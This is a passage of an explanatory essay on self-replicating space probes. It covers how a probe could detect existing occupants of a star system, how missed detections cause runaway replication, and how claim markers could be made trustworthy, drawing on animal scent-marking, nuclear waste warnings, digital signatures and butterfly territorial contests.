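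A builder could instead start with a 50 percent chance that the system as a whole is occupied, but the result would then depend on where the builder expects other probes to be. If a probe were equally likely to be in any of the four regions, d would be the average of the four shares, which is at most about 33 percent using the low figure for Earth. Finding nothing would then lower the chance of occupancy to about 40 percent. If a probe were almost certain to be in one of the belts, finding nothing would hardly change the chance.

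The shares also overstate d, because even a sharp image does not always make clear what an object is. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu note that a 10-metre satellite and a 10-metre boulder would look similar from lunar orbit. Radio astronomers measure d more directly, by adding simulated signals to real data and counting how many their software recovers. In *The Robots are Coming*, a review of such methods at the search programme Breakthrough Listen, Croft (2026) warns that software that performs well on simulated signals may still miss other kinds. Builders could hide dummy probes in their own system and count how many a prototype found, but this would test only the kinds of probe they had thought of.

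### Light, heat and radio signals

Even a dead probe would be visible in reflected sunlight, but it would be hard to tell from an asteroid. Lazio imagines a fully reflective craft with an area of one square kilometre, about 5 AU away. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a new survey telescope in Chile, could easily detect it. The same survey should also find more than a million objects in the asteroid belt and over 100,000 that share Jupiter's orbit. Telescopes on the ground cannot see the shapes of such small objects, so the craft would look like one more point of light. Radar can show details a few metres across, but the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so it works well only for objects that pass close to Earth.

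Villarroel and colleagues suggest looking for glints, the brief flashes of sunlight from flat, shiny surfaces. Human satellites and debris also produce many glints, so the team proposes ways to avoid them, such as using photographs taken before the launch of Sputnik in 1957 or space telescopes that look beyond satellite orbits. The team also tested a search inside Earth's shadow, where sunlight cannot reach a satellite and anything bright is probably producing its own light. In images from the Zwicky Transient Facility in California, they found some flashes and streaks that were not in any catalogue, and they regard these as reasons for a larger search. The shadow method cannot find a dead probe, because it detects only objects that emit light.

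A working probe also gives off heat. Lazio considers a 30-metre factory at 1,000 kelvin on an asteroid at 100 kelvin, in an image with pixels one kilometre wide. Total heat output rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the factory would emit about nine times as much heat as the rest of its pixel, and a camera sensitive to shorter infrared wavelengths could detect it. Lazio estimates that the factory would add only about 1 percent to the pixel's brightness, but that estimate treats brightness as proportional to temperature, which is accurate only at long wavelengths. To avoid detection by its heat, a factory could use a large radiator only slightly warmer than the ground.

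A dormant probe gives off no waste heat that could reveal it. Vidal and colleagues cite an engineering rule of thumb that a device wears out ten times faster when it is running, so a probe built to last for millennia might be dormant most of the time.

Radio signals would be easier to tell apart from natural sources, but a probe has no reason to point its antenna at whoever is looking for it. The beam from a transmitter like Voyager's covers about 0.002 percent of the sky. If it pointed in a random direction each time, a searcher would need to look about 35,000 times for an even chance of intercepting it. Lazio estimates that a laser beam would be at least 10,000 times less likely to hit Earth than a radio beam.

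Breakthrough Listen made an unusually sensitive search in 2025, when the comet 3I/ATLAS became the third known object to pass through the Solar System from interstellar space. Croft reports that radio telescopes in several countries observed it. The Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia did so less than a day before the comet's closest approach to Earth, and could have detected a transmitter radiating about 0.1 watts equally in all directions, roughly the power of a mobile phone. None of the searches found any sign that the comet was artificial. The value of d was close to 1 for a transmitter of that kind that was switched on at the time and using the frequencies observed, and zero for a silent craft.

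### Objects that steer

A probe that uses its engine departs from the path that gravity alone would give it. The Rubin Observatory's software links sightings from different nights into a single orbit, and it assumes that only gravity is acting. Croft describes a test in which White and colleagues gave simulated objects small extra accelerations, like those that escaping gas gives comets. For accelerations up to those of the most active known comets, the software linked at least 96 percent as many objects as it did with gravity alone. It failed when the acceleration was at least ten times that of any natural object.

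At least 98 percent of known objects have an extra acceleration below 10^−6 AU per day squared, or about two millionths of the gravity at Earth's surface. Anything above that level would deserve a closer look. A starship arriving at 12 percent of light speed and braking over ten years would decelerate at more than 5,000 times that level, and the software would probably fail to link sightings of it. The survey could therefore miss arriving craft, which must be counted in an occupancy check. Croft suggests treating objects that disappear from the data as a separate class of candidates.

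Astronomers have mistaken human spacecraft for asteroids. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which catalogues small bodies, listed a new near-Earth object that turned out to be the Tesla SpaceX launched in 2018. Lazio describes two earlier cases. An object called 2020 SO had an odd orbit, and its spectrum matched that of an old rocket stage. Another, 2001 DO47, was NASA's Wind spacecraft, which suddenly changed course when it fired its engines. In all three cases, people could compare the object with records of craft they had launched. A probe in an unfamiliar system would have no records of another builder's machines.

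### Why mining might look natural

A probe that has copied itself has used local material, but in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery argues that the traces would be hard to recognise on an asteroid. A self-replicating machine must make everything it needs from a limited set of materials, which favours recycling chemicals and minimising waste. It could use carbon monoxide to turn iron, nickel and cobalt into gases, separate them, and recover pure metal with little residue. Treating rock with acid would produce clay-like minerals, but many dark asteroids already seem to have dried-out minerals of this kind on their surfaces. Worn-out machines could be reused, and pits and broken rock would blend in because many asteroids are loose piles of rubble.

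Refuelling would leave even less evidence. Ellery calculates that astronomers would have to measure Jupiter's helium-3 to about one part in 10^12 to notice what one starship had taken as fuel.

Ellery considers the Moon a better place to look because it is geologically quiet, whereas Earth's surface erodes and renews itself. Ellery also expects a probe to put its main factory on a moon of this size, because some gravity makes materials easier to handle. If the factory ran on nuclear reactors fuelled with lunar thorium, the spent fuel could leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium-144 or barium-137. There is a precedent at Oklo in Gabon, where a shortage of uranium-235 in the ore revealed a natural nuclear reactor that had operated 1.8 billion years ago. Vidal and colleagues recount that the discovery at first led to speculation about an ancient civilization. A probe that found similar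 evidence could wrongly conclude that a system was occupied.

The reactor evidence would be widespread only if the industry were very large. Ellery's example has 1.5 million factories, each using two megawatts. By Ellery's figures, one factory would use only about 1.3 tonnes of thorium in 500 years. A lineage that obeyed a strict resource quota would leave little for the next visitor to find, so a quota that protects a system also makes an occupancy check less reliable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* predicts that surviving civilizations would expand this quietly. It still treats the absence of alien artefacts in the Solar System as evidence that no such civilization ever arose within reach, although Lazio's review shows that nobody has yet established this absence.

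Old traces also disappear. According to the Planetary Society's magazine The Planetary Report, impacts could destroy most artefacts within hundreds of millions of years, even on geologically inactive worlds. Lazio puts the limit for recognising an artefact at about one million years. The loss of old traces matters less for an occupancy check, which concerns present occupants, than for a quota based on the original stock.

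### Rocks that look like probes

A more sensitive check would miss fewer occupants but raise more false alarms. In 1945 an astronomer reported that Phobos, a moon of Mars, was moving in a way gravity did not explain. Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan later explored the idea that Phobos was artificial, but Vidal and colleagues say a finer analysis in 1969 traced the anomaly to errors in the data. A probe that took the 1945 report as evidence of occupancy would have left an empty system alone.

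A photograph taken at Palomar Observatory in April 1950 shows nine star-like points that are missing from plates taken half an hour earlier and six days later. Beatriz Villarroel and colleagues think such points could be glints from objects that were in orbit years before the first satellite. Other researchers have argued that they could be flaws in the photographic emulsion. Villarroel's team replied that such points are rarer inside Earth's shadow, which flaws would not explain, and Watters and colleagues challenged that analysis in 2026. Specialists with the original plates have not settled the matter after several years, and a probe working alone might have to decide on weaker evidence.

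False alarms are hard to avoid because a star system contains so many natural objects. Suppose a probe examines a million asteroids in an empty system with a test that wrongly flags one in 100,000. It will flag about ten, and the chance that it flags none is less than one in 20,000, so it would classify nearly every empty system as occupied. To keep the chance of a false alarm below about 10 percent, the test could wrongly flag no more than one asteroid in ten million. A quick first test followed by a closer look at the flagged objects could achieve this, much as astronomers measured the spectrum of 2020 SO only after noticing its orbit.

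### When missed neighbours cause runaway growth

Consider a region where every system already has a probe. Each settled probe launches b daughters over its lifetime, and each daughter survives the journey with probability s. On arrival, a daughter wrongly judges the system to be empty with probability e, the false-vacancy rate, which equals 1 − d. It then settles and starts copying. The average number of new settled probes for each existing one is

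R = b × s × e

If R is greater than 1, each generation of intruders is larger than the last and growth continues even though the region is full. If R is less than 1, the generations shrink, but the intruders still add up. A region that starts with N probes ends with

N(1 + R + R² + ...) = N / (1 − R)

At R = 0.9, this is ten times the intended population. To keep the excess to 10 percent, R must be no more than about 0.09. The table gives the highest acceptable false-vacancy rates when nine daughters in ten survive (s = 0.9).

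| Launches per settled probe | Example | Rate above which growth runs away | Rate that limits the excess to 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of the range in the *Quiet Expansion Filter* | 56 percent | 5 percent |
| 3 | High end of that range | 37 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 10 | The 1980 plan, without its limit on generations | 11 percent | 1 percent |
| 2,000 | A REPRO factory building one probe every 500 years for a million years | 0.06 percent | 0.005 percent |

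A lineage can therefore manage with a poor check if it makes few copies, but it needs a nearly perfect one if its factories never stop building. Based on the estimates for the Solar System, even a 10 percent miss rate would be hard to achieve when searching for a quiet probe in the asteroid belt. Limiting how many copies each probe makes would allow a less reliable check, as well as capping the total number of probes.

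Crowding could also slow the growth. Suppose a newcomer has an 80 percent chance of missing each occupant, independently of the others. It would miss two occupants 64 percent of the time and ten occupants only 11 percent of the time. If each probe launched ten copies and nine in ten survived, the check would stop growth at about ten probes per system instead of the intended one.

### Flaws that descendants inherit

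Independent mistakes tend to die out over generations, but an inherited flaw does not. Suppose 100 probes from a lineage with ten launches each arrive in occupied systems. In one version, every probe has a 5 percent chance of error, so about five of the 100 settle by mistake. R is 10 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.45, and the sixth generation after that would average fewer than one new intruder.

In the other version, 95 of the 100 probes have a perfect check, and five have a faulty sensor that always reports an empty system. The average error rate is the same, and again five probes settle. But their daughters inherit the fault, so for this branch e is 1 and R is 9. After six more generations there would be about 2.7 million new intruders. Crowding would not slow them, because the faulty sensor reports an empty system however many probes are there. A builder who measured only the average error rate of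 the first 100 probes would see no difference between the two versions.

Probes can inherit flaws from the original design as well as from copying errors. If the designers assumed that every working probe transmits, for example, every descendant would overlook the silent ones. Comparing results with related probes would not expose the mistake, because they would all make it. Sensors that work on different principles would offer more protection, especially if the probe copied itself only when none of them detected another probe.

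If probes mistake an empty system for an occupied one with probability f, the lineage can spread through empty space only if b × s × (1 − f) is greater than 1. With two launches per probe (b = 2) and nine in ten surviving (s = 0.9), f must be below 44 percent. With ten launches, f can be as high as 89 percent, although the lineage would then skip many empty systems on its first pass.

A probe whose sensor always reports an occupant never settles, so it makes no copies that would inherit the fault. The rest of the lineage can send another probe to the system it skipped, but if the first probe had the fault, the programme would end. Treating doubtful evidence as a sign of occupancy is therefore safer for a builder who fears uncontrolled spread more than failure.

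### Searching longer, calling and waiting

Repeating a search reduces errors that are independent from one search to the next. If the chance of occupancy starts at 50 percent, two searches that find nothing would lower it to below 1 percent, provided each could detect nine occupants in ten. If each could detect only one in ten, 44 searches would be needed. But if one occupant in ten is of a kind that the instruments can never detect, no number of repeats could lower the chance below about 9 percent.

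A longer search helps most with occupants that are active only occasionally. If a resident wakes for one year in every hundred, a one-year search has only about a 2 percent chance of overlapping with a waking period, while a 99-year search is certain to. Searching for an extra century would lengthen REPRO's 1,550-year copying cycle by about 6 percent, a small delay for a probe with no deadline. No search of this kind, however long, would find a resident that never does anything visible.

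A newcomer could broadcast a question and wait for a reply instead of looking for a silent resident. This works best within a lineage, because the builders can require every probe to listen and answer. A signal takes about seven hours to travel 50 AU, so a reply from among the planets would arrive within a day. A reply from the outer Oort cloud, about 100,000 AU away, would take a little over three years. A dormant resident would detect the question only if its receiver was on.

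If a search misses 20 percent of occupants and a call independently misses 10 percent, the two together miss 2 percent. In a lineage where each probe launches ten others and nine in ten survive, adding the call to the search would reduce R from 1.8 to 0.18 and prevent a runaway.

A call is less reliable between probes of different lineages. The receiving probe might not recognise it, or might stay silent to avoid being attacked. Ellery describes the "dark forest" hypothesis that civilizations hide because any other might destroy them. Calling would also reveal the caller's position.

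Waiting before copying gives a resident time to notice the newcomer and object. This could work better than a search by the newcomer, because a starship is easiest to detect when it arrives. Ellery cites an estimate that X-rays from a fusion engine would be detectable from about a light-year away, so a resident with a suitable telescope could see a ship like REPRO braking years before it reached the planets. Waiting would also help when two probes arrive at nearly the same time, since each could detect the other before either had built anything.

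Calling and waiting both work only if the resident probe is present and able to transmit. If its transmitter has failed, or if it has left to launch copies elsewhere and is due to return, a newcomer could learn of its claim only from a marker it had placed in the system.

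## Marking a claim so that others can trust it: scent marks and nuclear waste warnings

A claim marker is an object or signal that a probe leaves in a star system it has settled. It identifies the owner and the system, gives the claim's start date, and lets a newcomer work out whether the claim is still active. Reading a marker would be much easier than searching for a silent probe, as long as newcomers could trust the marker.

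A marker can mislead in three ways. The owner may have made a false claim, for example to a system it has never visited. Someone else may have forged the marker. Or the marker and its owner may last for different lengths of time. An old marker may keep newcomers out of an abandoned system, or a working owner may lose its claim because its marker has worn away.

Mammals that mark their territories with scent face all three problems. People who plan warnings for buried nuclear waste have had to think hardest about how long a marker lasts.

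### Scent marks as a record of occupation

Gosling and Roberts (2001) suggest in *Scent-Marking by Male Mammals* that a male cannot fake a pattern of scent marks, because he has to be present, and dominant over his rivals, for as long as it takes to make. This would explain why so many mammals leave scent on objects, where it may fade before another animal finds it, even though some species can send scent straight through the air, which seems more efficient. *Scent Marking Strategies in Mammals* likewise argues that only a long-term resident has had the chance to cover an area with marks.

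Scent marks remain an accurate record of ownership because owners correct them. Male hartebeest, a large African antelope, mark piles of dung. A male trying to take over a territory may enter it every day and mark the dung piles instead of confronting the resident. The resident follows, paws away the new marks and replaces them with his own, and only then chases the intruder. After days or weeks, the intruder sometimes wins the territory. A resident probe could likewise patrol its markers and remove any left by rivals. If a rival's marker had stood beside the owner's for a thousand years, a newcomer would have good reason to doubt that the owner was still working.

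Marks also help a newcomer recognise the owner when the two meet. In an experiment that Gosling and Roberts describe, male mice fought a resident less intensely when the floor carried that resident's scent than when it carried a third male's. Biologists call this scent-matching. The newcomer only has to remember the marks it has just smelled, so it can recognise an owner it has never met.

### Freshness and identity

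A recent mark is better evidence of ownership than an old one. Rich and Hurst (1999), in *The competing countermarks hypothesis*, altered the scent marks in the territories of neighbouring male house mice. Females ready to mate were more attracted to owners that had countermarked a rival's scent, by marking on or near it, than to owners whose own marks a rival had countermarked. Rich and Hurst then deposited marks and countermarks with or without a 24-hour difference in age. The age difference was important for the females to choose consistently, which suggests that they were judging which male had marked last.

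Scent marks also expire on their own. According to Gosling and Roberts, subordinate mice avoid a dominant male's urine for up to 48 hours but not after 72. Marks stay effective for about 7 days in klipspringer antelopes and 100 days in hamsters. Brown hyenas leave two secretions together. One lasts a long time and probably identifies the owner, while the other evaporates, so a later visitor can estimate how recently the owner was there.

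A claim marker could have the same two parts. An engraved plate would permanently record the owner, the system and the starting date, and a signal that the owner had to renew would show that the claim was still active. The plate could also record the original mass of the asteroid belt and how much of it the owner had mined. Later visitors would need both figures for a shared resource quota, even after the owner had gone.

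It is harder to identify who left a mark. Mouse urine contains a mixture of proteins that varies between individuals, and biologists have tested whether mice use it to tell their own marks from a rival's. They put urine samples in the home enclosures of 11 wild-derived males for 21 hours. Some samples were the male's own urine, and others were his own urine with an extra protein added, making up 20 percent of the total. The males left significantly more scent marks in response to the altered samples, as they do when they find a rival's urine. In a related test, they did not distinguish their own urine from that of a brother with the same protein mixture.

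Penn, Zala and Luzynski (2022), in *Regulation of Sexually Dimorphic Expression of Major Urinary Proteins*, doubt that these proteins act as a fixed identifier. They point out that the only study to measure the genetic variation within wild populations found unusually little, and that the amounts of the different proteins change with age, health and social status. The experiment shows that mice notice a change in the mixture, but not that every mouse has its own mixture.

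Probes would have an extreme form of the brothers' problem, because a copied probe is identical to its parent unless the builders arrange otherwise. If both signed their markers with the same secret code, a newcomer could not tell which of them owned a system. Each new probe would have to generate its own code, and its parent would have to certify it.

### Does a marker have to be expensive?

The best-known explanation of honest signals is the handicap principle, which holds that a signal is reliable because it imposes a burden that only a high-quality individual can bear. The usual example is the peacock's train, but *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* cites evidence that the train does not hinder movement, and that males with longer trains take off faster. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* concludes that an honest signal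 can impose almost no burden if faking it would impose a large enough one.

Let v be the benefit of having others believe a claim, c₁ the cost of a marker to a real owner, and c₂ its cost to a bluffer. Only real owners gain by marking when

c₁ < v < c₂

Suppose a claim that others believe is worth 100 units of resources. If making a marker takes everyone 50 units, both owners and bluffers gain by making one, so the marker doesn't show whether the claim is true. If it takes owners 1 unit and bluffers 150, only owners gain, which makes the marker reliable. Builders should therefore look for a marker that is easy for a resident owner to make and hard for anyone else.

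Scent marking seems to have some of this character, although the evidence on how much it burdens the animal is mixed. Gosling and Roberts report that male mice that marked more grew more slowly. Dominant males that were smaller than their subordinate partners marked more than larger dominant males did, and lost their position more often. This suggests that keeping up the signal is harder on weaker males. Penn and colleagues say it is unknown whether producing the proteins reduces survival or reproduction more in weaker males. They add that the proteins may save a dominant male effort, because longer-lasting marks need replacing less often.

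*Regulation of volatile and non-volatile pheromone attractants depends upon male social status* found that males increased their output of urinary protein only after they acquired a territory, which suggests that much of the effort behind a scent mark goes into winning the territory. The University of Liverpool's *Scent marks signal competitive ability* likewise attributes the reliability of the marks to the effort of competing with other males for the chance to leave them.

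Some signals are credible because of physical limits rather than the resources needed to produce them. If a newcomer sends a new random number and receives a correctly signed reply 14 hours later, a device that can use the owner's secret code must be within about 50 AU, because a signal could not travel farther and back in that time. Cryptographers call this distance bounding. A reply from another star could not arrive that soon, but a bluffer could leave a small device in the system to send one.

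### Markers meant to last 10,000 years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico stores waste from nuclear weapons production in a salt bed about 650 metres underground. The waste will remain dangerous for so long that today's institutions may disappear first, and people drill for oil and gas nearby. Sandia National Laboratories therefore asked 13 experts in two teams to design markers that would deter accidental intrusion for 10,000 years. Kathleen Trauth, Stephen Hora and Robert Guzowski published the results in 1993 in *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*.

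One team proposed landscapes that would feel threatening even to people who could not read the inscriptions, such as a field of huge stone thorns or a black slab that would become unbearably hot in the sun. The other team relied more on earthworks and inscribed monuments. The messages had several levels, ranging from a statement that people had made something here, to a warning of danger, to detailed scientific information.

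Both teams expected the markers to become less effective over time. Their estimates also depended on how technically advanced the future society was, and on who was digging and why. A warning works only if the marker survives and someone finds it, understands it and acts on it. If each of these four steps had a 90 percent chance of success, the warning would work only 66 percent of the time. Extra copies help mainly with survival. If ten stones each had an even chance of lasting, there would be only about a 0.1 percent chance that none did. But if all ten carried the same forgotten language, nobody could read them. The teams therefore recommended combining languages, pictures and scientific diagrams.

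The most common criticism is that a monument may attract the people it is meant to keep away. Ancient robbers broke into almost every royal tomb in Egypt's Valley of the Kings. To reduce this risk, the study proposed truthful messages and materials with little recycling value. An unmarked site would attract fewer curious visitors, but at WIPP it would not stop a crew drilling for oil.

Scent marks carry a similar risk. Roberts, Gosling and colleagues (2001), in *Scent-marking by male mice under the risk of predation*, concluded that marking at high rates puts male mice in particular danger from predators. Gosling and Roberts add that marks may advertise a resource worth fighting for. For probes, the risk depends on what newcomers are looking for. A newcomer looking for metal would probably examine the asteroids anyway, so a marker there would reveal little, but the same marker would show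 a newcomer looking for probes to destroy where to search.

Builders could hide a marker from some visitors by burying it. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery suggests that a visiting probe might have buried gifts with asteroid material on the Moon, in return for the resources it used. Only a civilization with fairly advanced technology could find them. A buried claim marker would also escape casual damage, but a newcomer might finish building its factory before finding it.

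### Survival and placement on an airless moon

An airless moon has none of the rain, wind or vegetation that damage monuments on Earth, and nobody to carry away the stones. Micrometeorites wear down exposed lunar rock by only about a millimetre in a million years, so an inscription a centimetre deep could remain legible for several million years if no larger impact hit it. Even Lazio's more cautious limit of about a million years for recognising an artefact is a hundred times the period considered for WIPP.

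Moving parts and electronics would fare much worse. The surface temperature near the Moon's equator changes by nearly 300°C between day and night, and a marker would go through about 124,000 of these cycles in 10,000 years. Dust can also damage simple equipment. The reflectors that Apollo astronauts left still return laser light to Earth, but Tom Murphy and colleagues reported in 2010 that the returning light was only about a tenth as strong as expected, and they suspected dust. A plate could therefore easily outlast both its owner and the transmitter beside it.

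This matters more for a claim than for a warning. WIPP's warning will still be true after its builders are gone, but a claim to a star system becomes false when its owner stops working. More durable markers would therefore improve the warning but also keep abandoned claims in place for longer.

Newcomers also need to know where to look for marks. Gosling and Roberts describe a model in which an owner loses least to intruders by placing a ring of marks at about 80 percent of the territory's radius. Hyenas with very large territories mark closer to the centre, because a long boundary would have wide gaps between marks. The boundary of a star system is far too large to mark, so the hyenas' method suits probes better. Many mammals look for marks; ring-tailed lemurs in a large enclosure, for example, investigated 62 percent of new marks within ten minutes. A lineage could agree on a few places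 that every newcomer must inspect, such as the largest moon of each giant planet.

### Copied, outdated and forged signatures

A digital signature would let a newcomer check who made a marker. The owner has a secret number, called a private key, and a matching public key that others can know. It combines the private key with the text of the claim to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. The check fails if even one character of the claim has changed.

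The signature protects only the text it covers. If the text gives the owner and date but not the star, a rival could copy the marker to a thousand other systems and every copy would pass the check. Including the star's identity would prevent this. The text would need the star's brightness, the masses of its planets, and its position on a stated date, because stars move.

An old marker can also mislead even if nobody changes its text. Suppose an owner gives up a system and replaces its marker with a signed notice that the system is free. A rival that had kept the old marker could remove the notice and put the marker back, which is called a replay attack. A newcomer would see a genuine signature and could not tell that the claim was out of date unless it had an expiry date or a neighbouring probe had kept a copy of the notice.

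Copies held by neighbours would also make it harder to backdate a claim. If an owner sent its claim to probes in several nearby systems on arrival, each would record the date of receipt. A rival could later write an earlier date on its own marker, but the neighbours would have no record of receiving its claim at that time.

A forger could also steal the private key from a dead probe, or find a mathematical way to break the signature scheme. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published results from an internal model, including a new quantum attack on certain problems in lattice cryptography. ML-DSA, a US signature standard issued in 2024, is based on lattice cryptography. A panel of cryptographers concluded that ML-DSA is not broken by the attack, but they expect the attack to improve (Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*,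 2026).

No one can promise that a signature scheme will remain secure for 10,000 years. An active owner could re-sign its claim whenever its lineage adopted a better scheme. An abandoned marker would keep its original signature, and once that scheme was broken, anyone could forge equally convincing markers.

### Claiming systems nobody has visited

A valid signature does not make a claim true. A lineage could sign claims to every star within 100 light-years and broadcast them from home. Newcomers could ignore any claim without a marker in the system itself, but placing markers would take far less material than settlement. The non-fuel mass of one REPRO, 5.6 × 10^8 kg, would be enough for 56,000 marker-carrying craft of ten tonnes each. If these craft needed the same proportion of fuel as a REPRO, a lineage could claim 56,000 systems with about the material needed to send one REPRO to a single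 system.

Whether such a bluff pays depends partly on the chance of discovery. Let v again be the benefit of a successful bluff, c the cost of the marker, q the chance that a newcomer exposes it, and L the loss that follows. The bluff pays if

(1 − q)v > c + qL

With v = 100, c = 1 and L = 50, bluffing is worthwhile unless newcomers expose at least 66 percent of false claims. If L is 1,000, exposing 9 percent is enough to deter it. Newcomers could increase the penalty, L, by refusing to honour any other claim from a lineage they caught bluffing. But news of the bluff would travel no faster than light, and if a single mutant made the false claim, the penalty would also fall on honest members of its lineage.

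It would be better to require a marker that only a working factory could easily produce. For example, the owner might have to cut a 10,000-tonne block of rock every century and add it to a row. A full-grown REPRO factory, with 346,000 tonnes of machinery, could do this with little effort, but a ten-tonne marker craft could not. The blocks would accumulate like scent marks, and a newcomer could check that the older ones had more micrometeorite pits and more of the isotopes that cosmic rays produce in exposed rock. These differences would be slight over a few centuries and clearer over many thousands of years. Over a million years, the blocks would use less than a ten-billionth of the asteroid belt's mass.

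This would show that the owner had industry in the system, but not that the owner needed the whole system, so a lineage could still keep others out of vast amounts of material by maintaining one small factory. It would also fail to verify new claims, because a newly arrived probe would have no blocks to show.

### How long a claim should last without renewal

An expiry date stops a durable marker from reserving a system forever. The owner has to renew the claim at regular intervals, and the claim ends after a set number of missed renewals. If the builders set that number too low, a working owner may lose its system because of a temporary fault, and if they set it too high, abandoned systems stay closed longer than necessary.

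The table assumes that an owner renews every 100 years and that each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of failure. The delay is the average for an owner that stops working at a random time between renewals.

| Missed renewals that end a claim | Average delay before an abandoned system opens | Claims wrongly ended in a million years of occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 years | About 90 |
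| 5 | 450 years | 0.09 |
| 10 | 950 years | Fewer than one in a million |

Five missed renewals would be a reasonable limit under these assumptions. Waiting for five would take less than a third of REPRO's 1,550-year copying cycle, and a working owner would lose its claim only about once in 11 million years. But real failures are often not independent. A broken transmitter would miss every renewal until the owner repaired it, so a probe that was dormant for 1,000 years at a time would need a longer limit or a separate device to renew its claim. That device might keep renewing the claim after the owner had failed, unless it first checked that the factory still worked.

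Expiry also depends on whether the newcomer can read the date. Probes from one lineage could share a calendar, but other visitors would need a physical reference. The record covers on the two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, have two. One is a map of 14 pulsars, spinning stars that slow down at measurable rates. The other is a small patch of uranium-238, half of which decays in about 4.5 billion years. After a million years only about 0.016 percent would have decayed, so the finder would need precise instruments to date it. A forger could add decay products to make a patch look older, or use freshly purified uranium to make it look new.

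A newcomer from another lineage might understand the date on a marker but not know how often it should be renewed. If the newcomer applied its own limit and expected a renewal every century, an owner that renewed every 10,000 years would seem to have abandoned the system. The marker would have to show its renewal interval in a form that strangers could work out, perhaps as a series of past renewals with equal gaps. Even then, a fresh and genuine marker would show only that the system had an owner. Whether the newcomer had reason to leave would depend on what it could gain or lose in a contest.

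## Why intruders yield to owners: the speckled wood butterfly and contest theory

A probe that finds a valid claim to a star system can leave or fight. Animals that enter an occupied territory have the same choice, and the intruder usually retreats, often after only a brief display. Biologists disagree about why, and much of their debate concerns the speckled wood butterfly. Intruders may follow a convention that whoever came first keeps the territory, or they may retreat because owners tend to be better fighters. Builders could program a convention into probes of any strength, but if retreat depends on strength, a claim will protect a system only as well as its owner can defend it.

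### Sunspots in Wytham Woods

In the summer of 1976, Nick Davies watched male speckled wood butterflies (*Pararge aegeria*) in Wytham Woods near Oxford. Each male perched in a patch of sunlight on the woodland floor and waited for females, following the patch as it moved 20 or 30 metres in a day. When another male came down from the treetops, the two made a short spiral flight, and the intruder left within seconds. Davies discussed the study forty years later in an interview with Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Davies 1978*.

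Davies caught owners in a net and kept them away. Each time, a male from the treetops settled in the empty sunspot and began to defend it, so the spiral flights had been keeping rivals out. Davies then released the original owner. The newcomer won every contest, even when it had held the sunspot for only a few minutes and the original owner had held it for several hours. To check that captivity had not weakened the owners, Davies released some of them onto empty sunspots, and they all quickly resettled.

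In the last test, Davies tried to slip a second male into an occupied sunspot without the owner noticing. He succeeded only five times, because owners usually spotted the intruder at once. By the time the two males met, both had settled in the patch, and neither gave way. They fought hard, and Davies compared them to two drivers going for the same parking space. In the excitement, he forgot to record who won.

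The 1978 paper, subtitled "the resident always wins", seemed to confirm a theory that John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker had published two years earlier. They argued that ownership can settle a contest even when owners are no stronger than intruders and don't value the territory more highly.

### Later tests on the same butterfly

Wickman and Wiklund's Swedish study, *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (1983), found the opposite. In 17 cases, an owner left its sunspot for a few minutes, returned to find a newcomer there, and regained the spot. Contests averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days, and 10 seconds after a week. Wickman and Wiklund suggested that sunspots matter most as meeting places in cool weather, and so lose value as the season warms up.

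That may explain part of the disagreement. Davies worked in an exceptionally sunny summer, when sunspots were plentiful and most males held one sooner or later. He now thinks intruders retreated quickly because a sunspot that would soon be free anyway was not worth a long fight.

Another suggestion was that the warmer male wins. Basking warms an owner's flight muscles, and a netted male may cool down, which would explain why Davies's owners lost so soon after capture. Davies doubted this because males in the treetops were also in the sun. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, experimented on two populations and ruled out both body temperature and the use of ownership as an arbitrary cue. They proposed that naturally aggressive males accumulate as owners, and that each win makes the next more likely. This fits the Swedish observations better than those from Wytham,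 where the supposedly more aggressive male lost every time.

Motivation also affects who wins. Martin Bergman and colleagues put 60 pairs of males in large outdoor cages, each with one good sunspot. *Are Territory Disputes Between Male Butterflies Influenced by Motivation?* (Gremban, 2016) reports that a male had to win five contests in a row to be declared the winner. The team then removed the winner and left the loser for half an hour, either with a female or alone. By the time the winner returned, the loser had taken over the sunspot. Losers that had met a female won 53 percent of the rematches, while those kept alone won 17 percent. *Knowledge is power for the sun spot owners* (abugblog, 2011) adds that losers that had met a female also had longer and more intense fights. If ownership alone settled contests, both groups should have won nearly every rematch, because both held the sunspot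 when the rival returned.

In *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, Kaiser, Merckx and Van Dyck (2019) found that more active and exploratory males were more likely to win. Males with a red identification mark were also more likely to win than males with a green one, although speckled woods have no receptors for red. Davies had marked several hundred males in various colours and never checked whether the colour made a difference.

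Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, questions whether these flights are contests. Butterflies have no weapons, and nobody has shown that a male can tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. Each male may chase the other because it could be a receptive female, and give up when that seems unlikely. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* similarly suggests that rivals may have chased red-marked males for less time because they found them less attractive.

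Across butterfly species, owners win more often than intruders. Kemp and Wiklund concluded in *Fighting without weaponry* that the best-supported reason is that better competitors become owners. But they also found that confusion over ownership consistently affected how long contests lasted, which suggests that convention plays some part. Birds show a similar effect. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed pairs of great tits and released them after other pairs had moved in. The resulting contests were longer than usual and more likely to involve physical fighting, and the replacements won more often the longer they had held the territory. Ownership therefore affects how hard animals fight, but the speckled wood is no longer good evidence that ownership alone can settle a contest.

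### The hawk-dove game

In the theory behind the convention, which does not depend on the butterfly, two individuals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury reduces its payoff by C. A dove displays but retreats if attacked. When two hawks or two doves meet, each player has an even chance of getting the prize, though only hawks fight for it. The table shows the average payoff to the player on the left.

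| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

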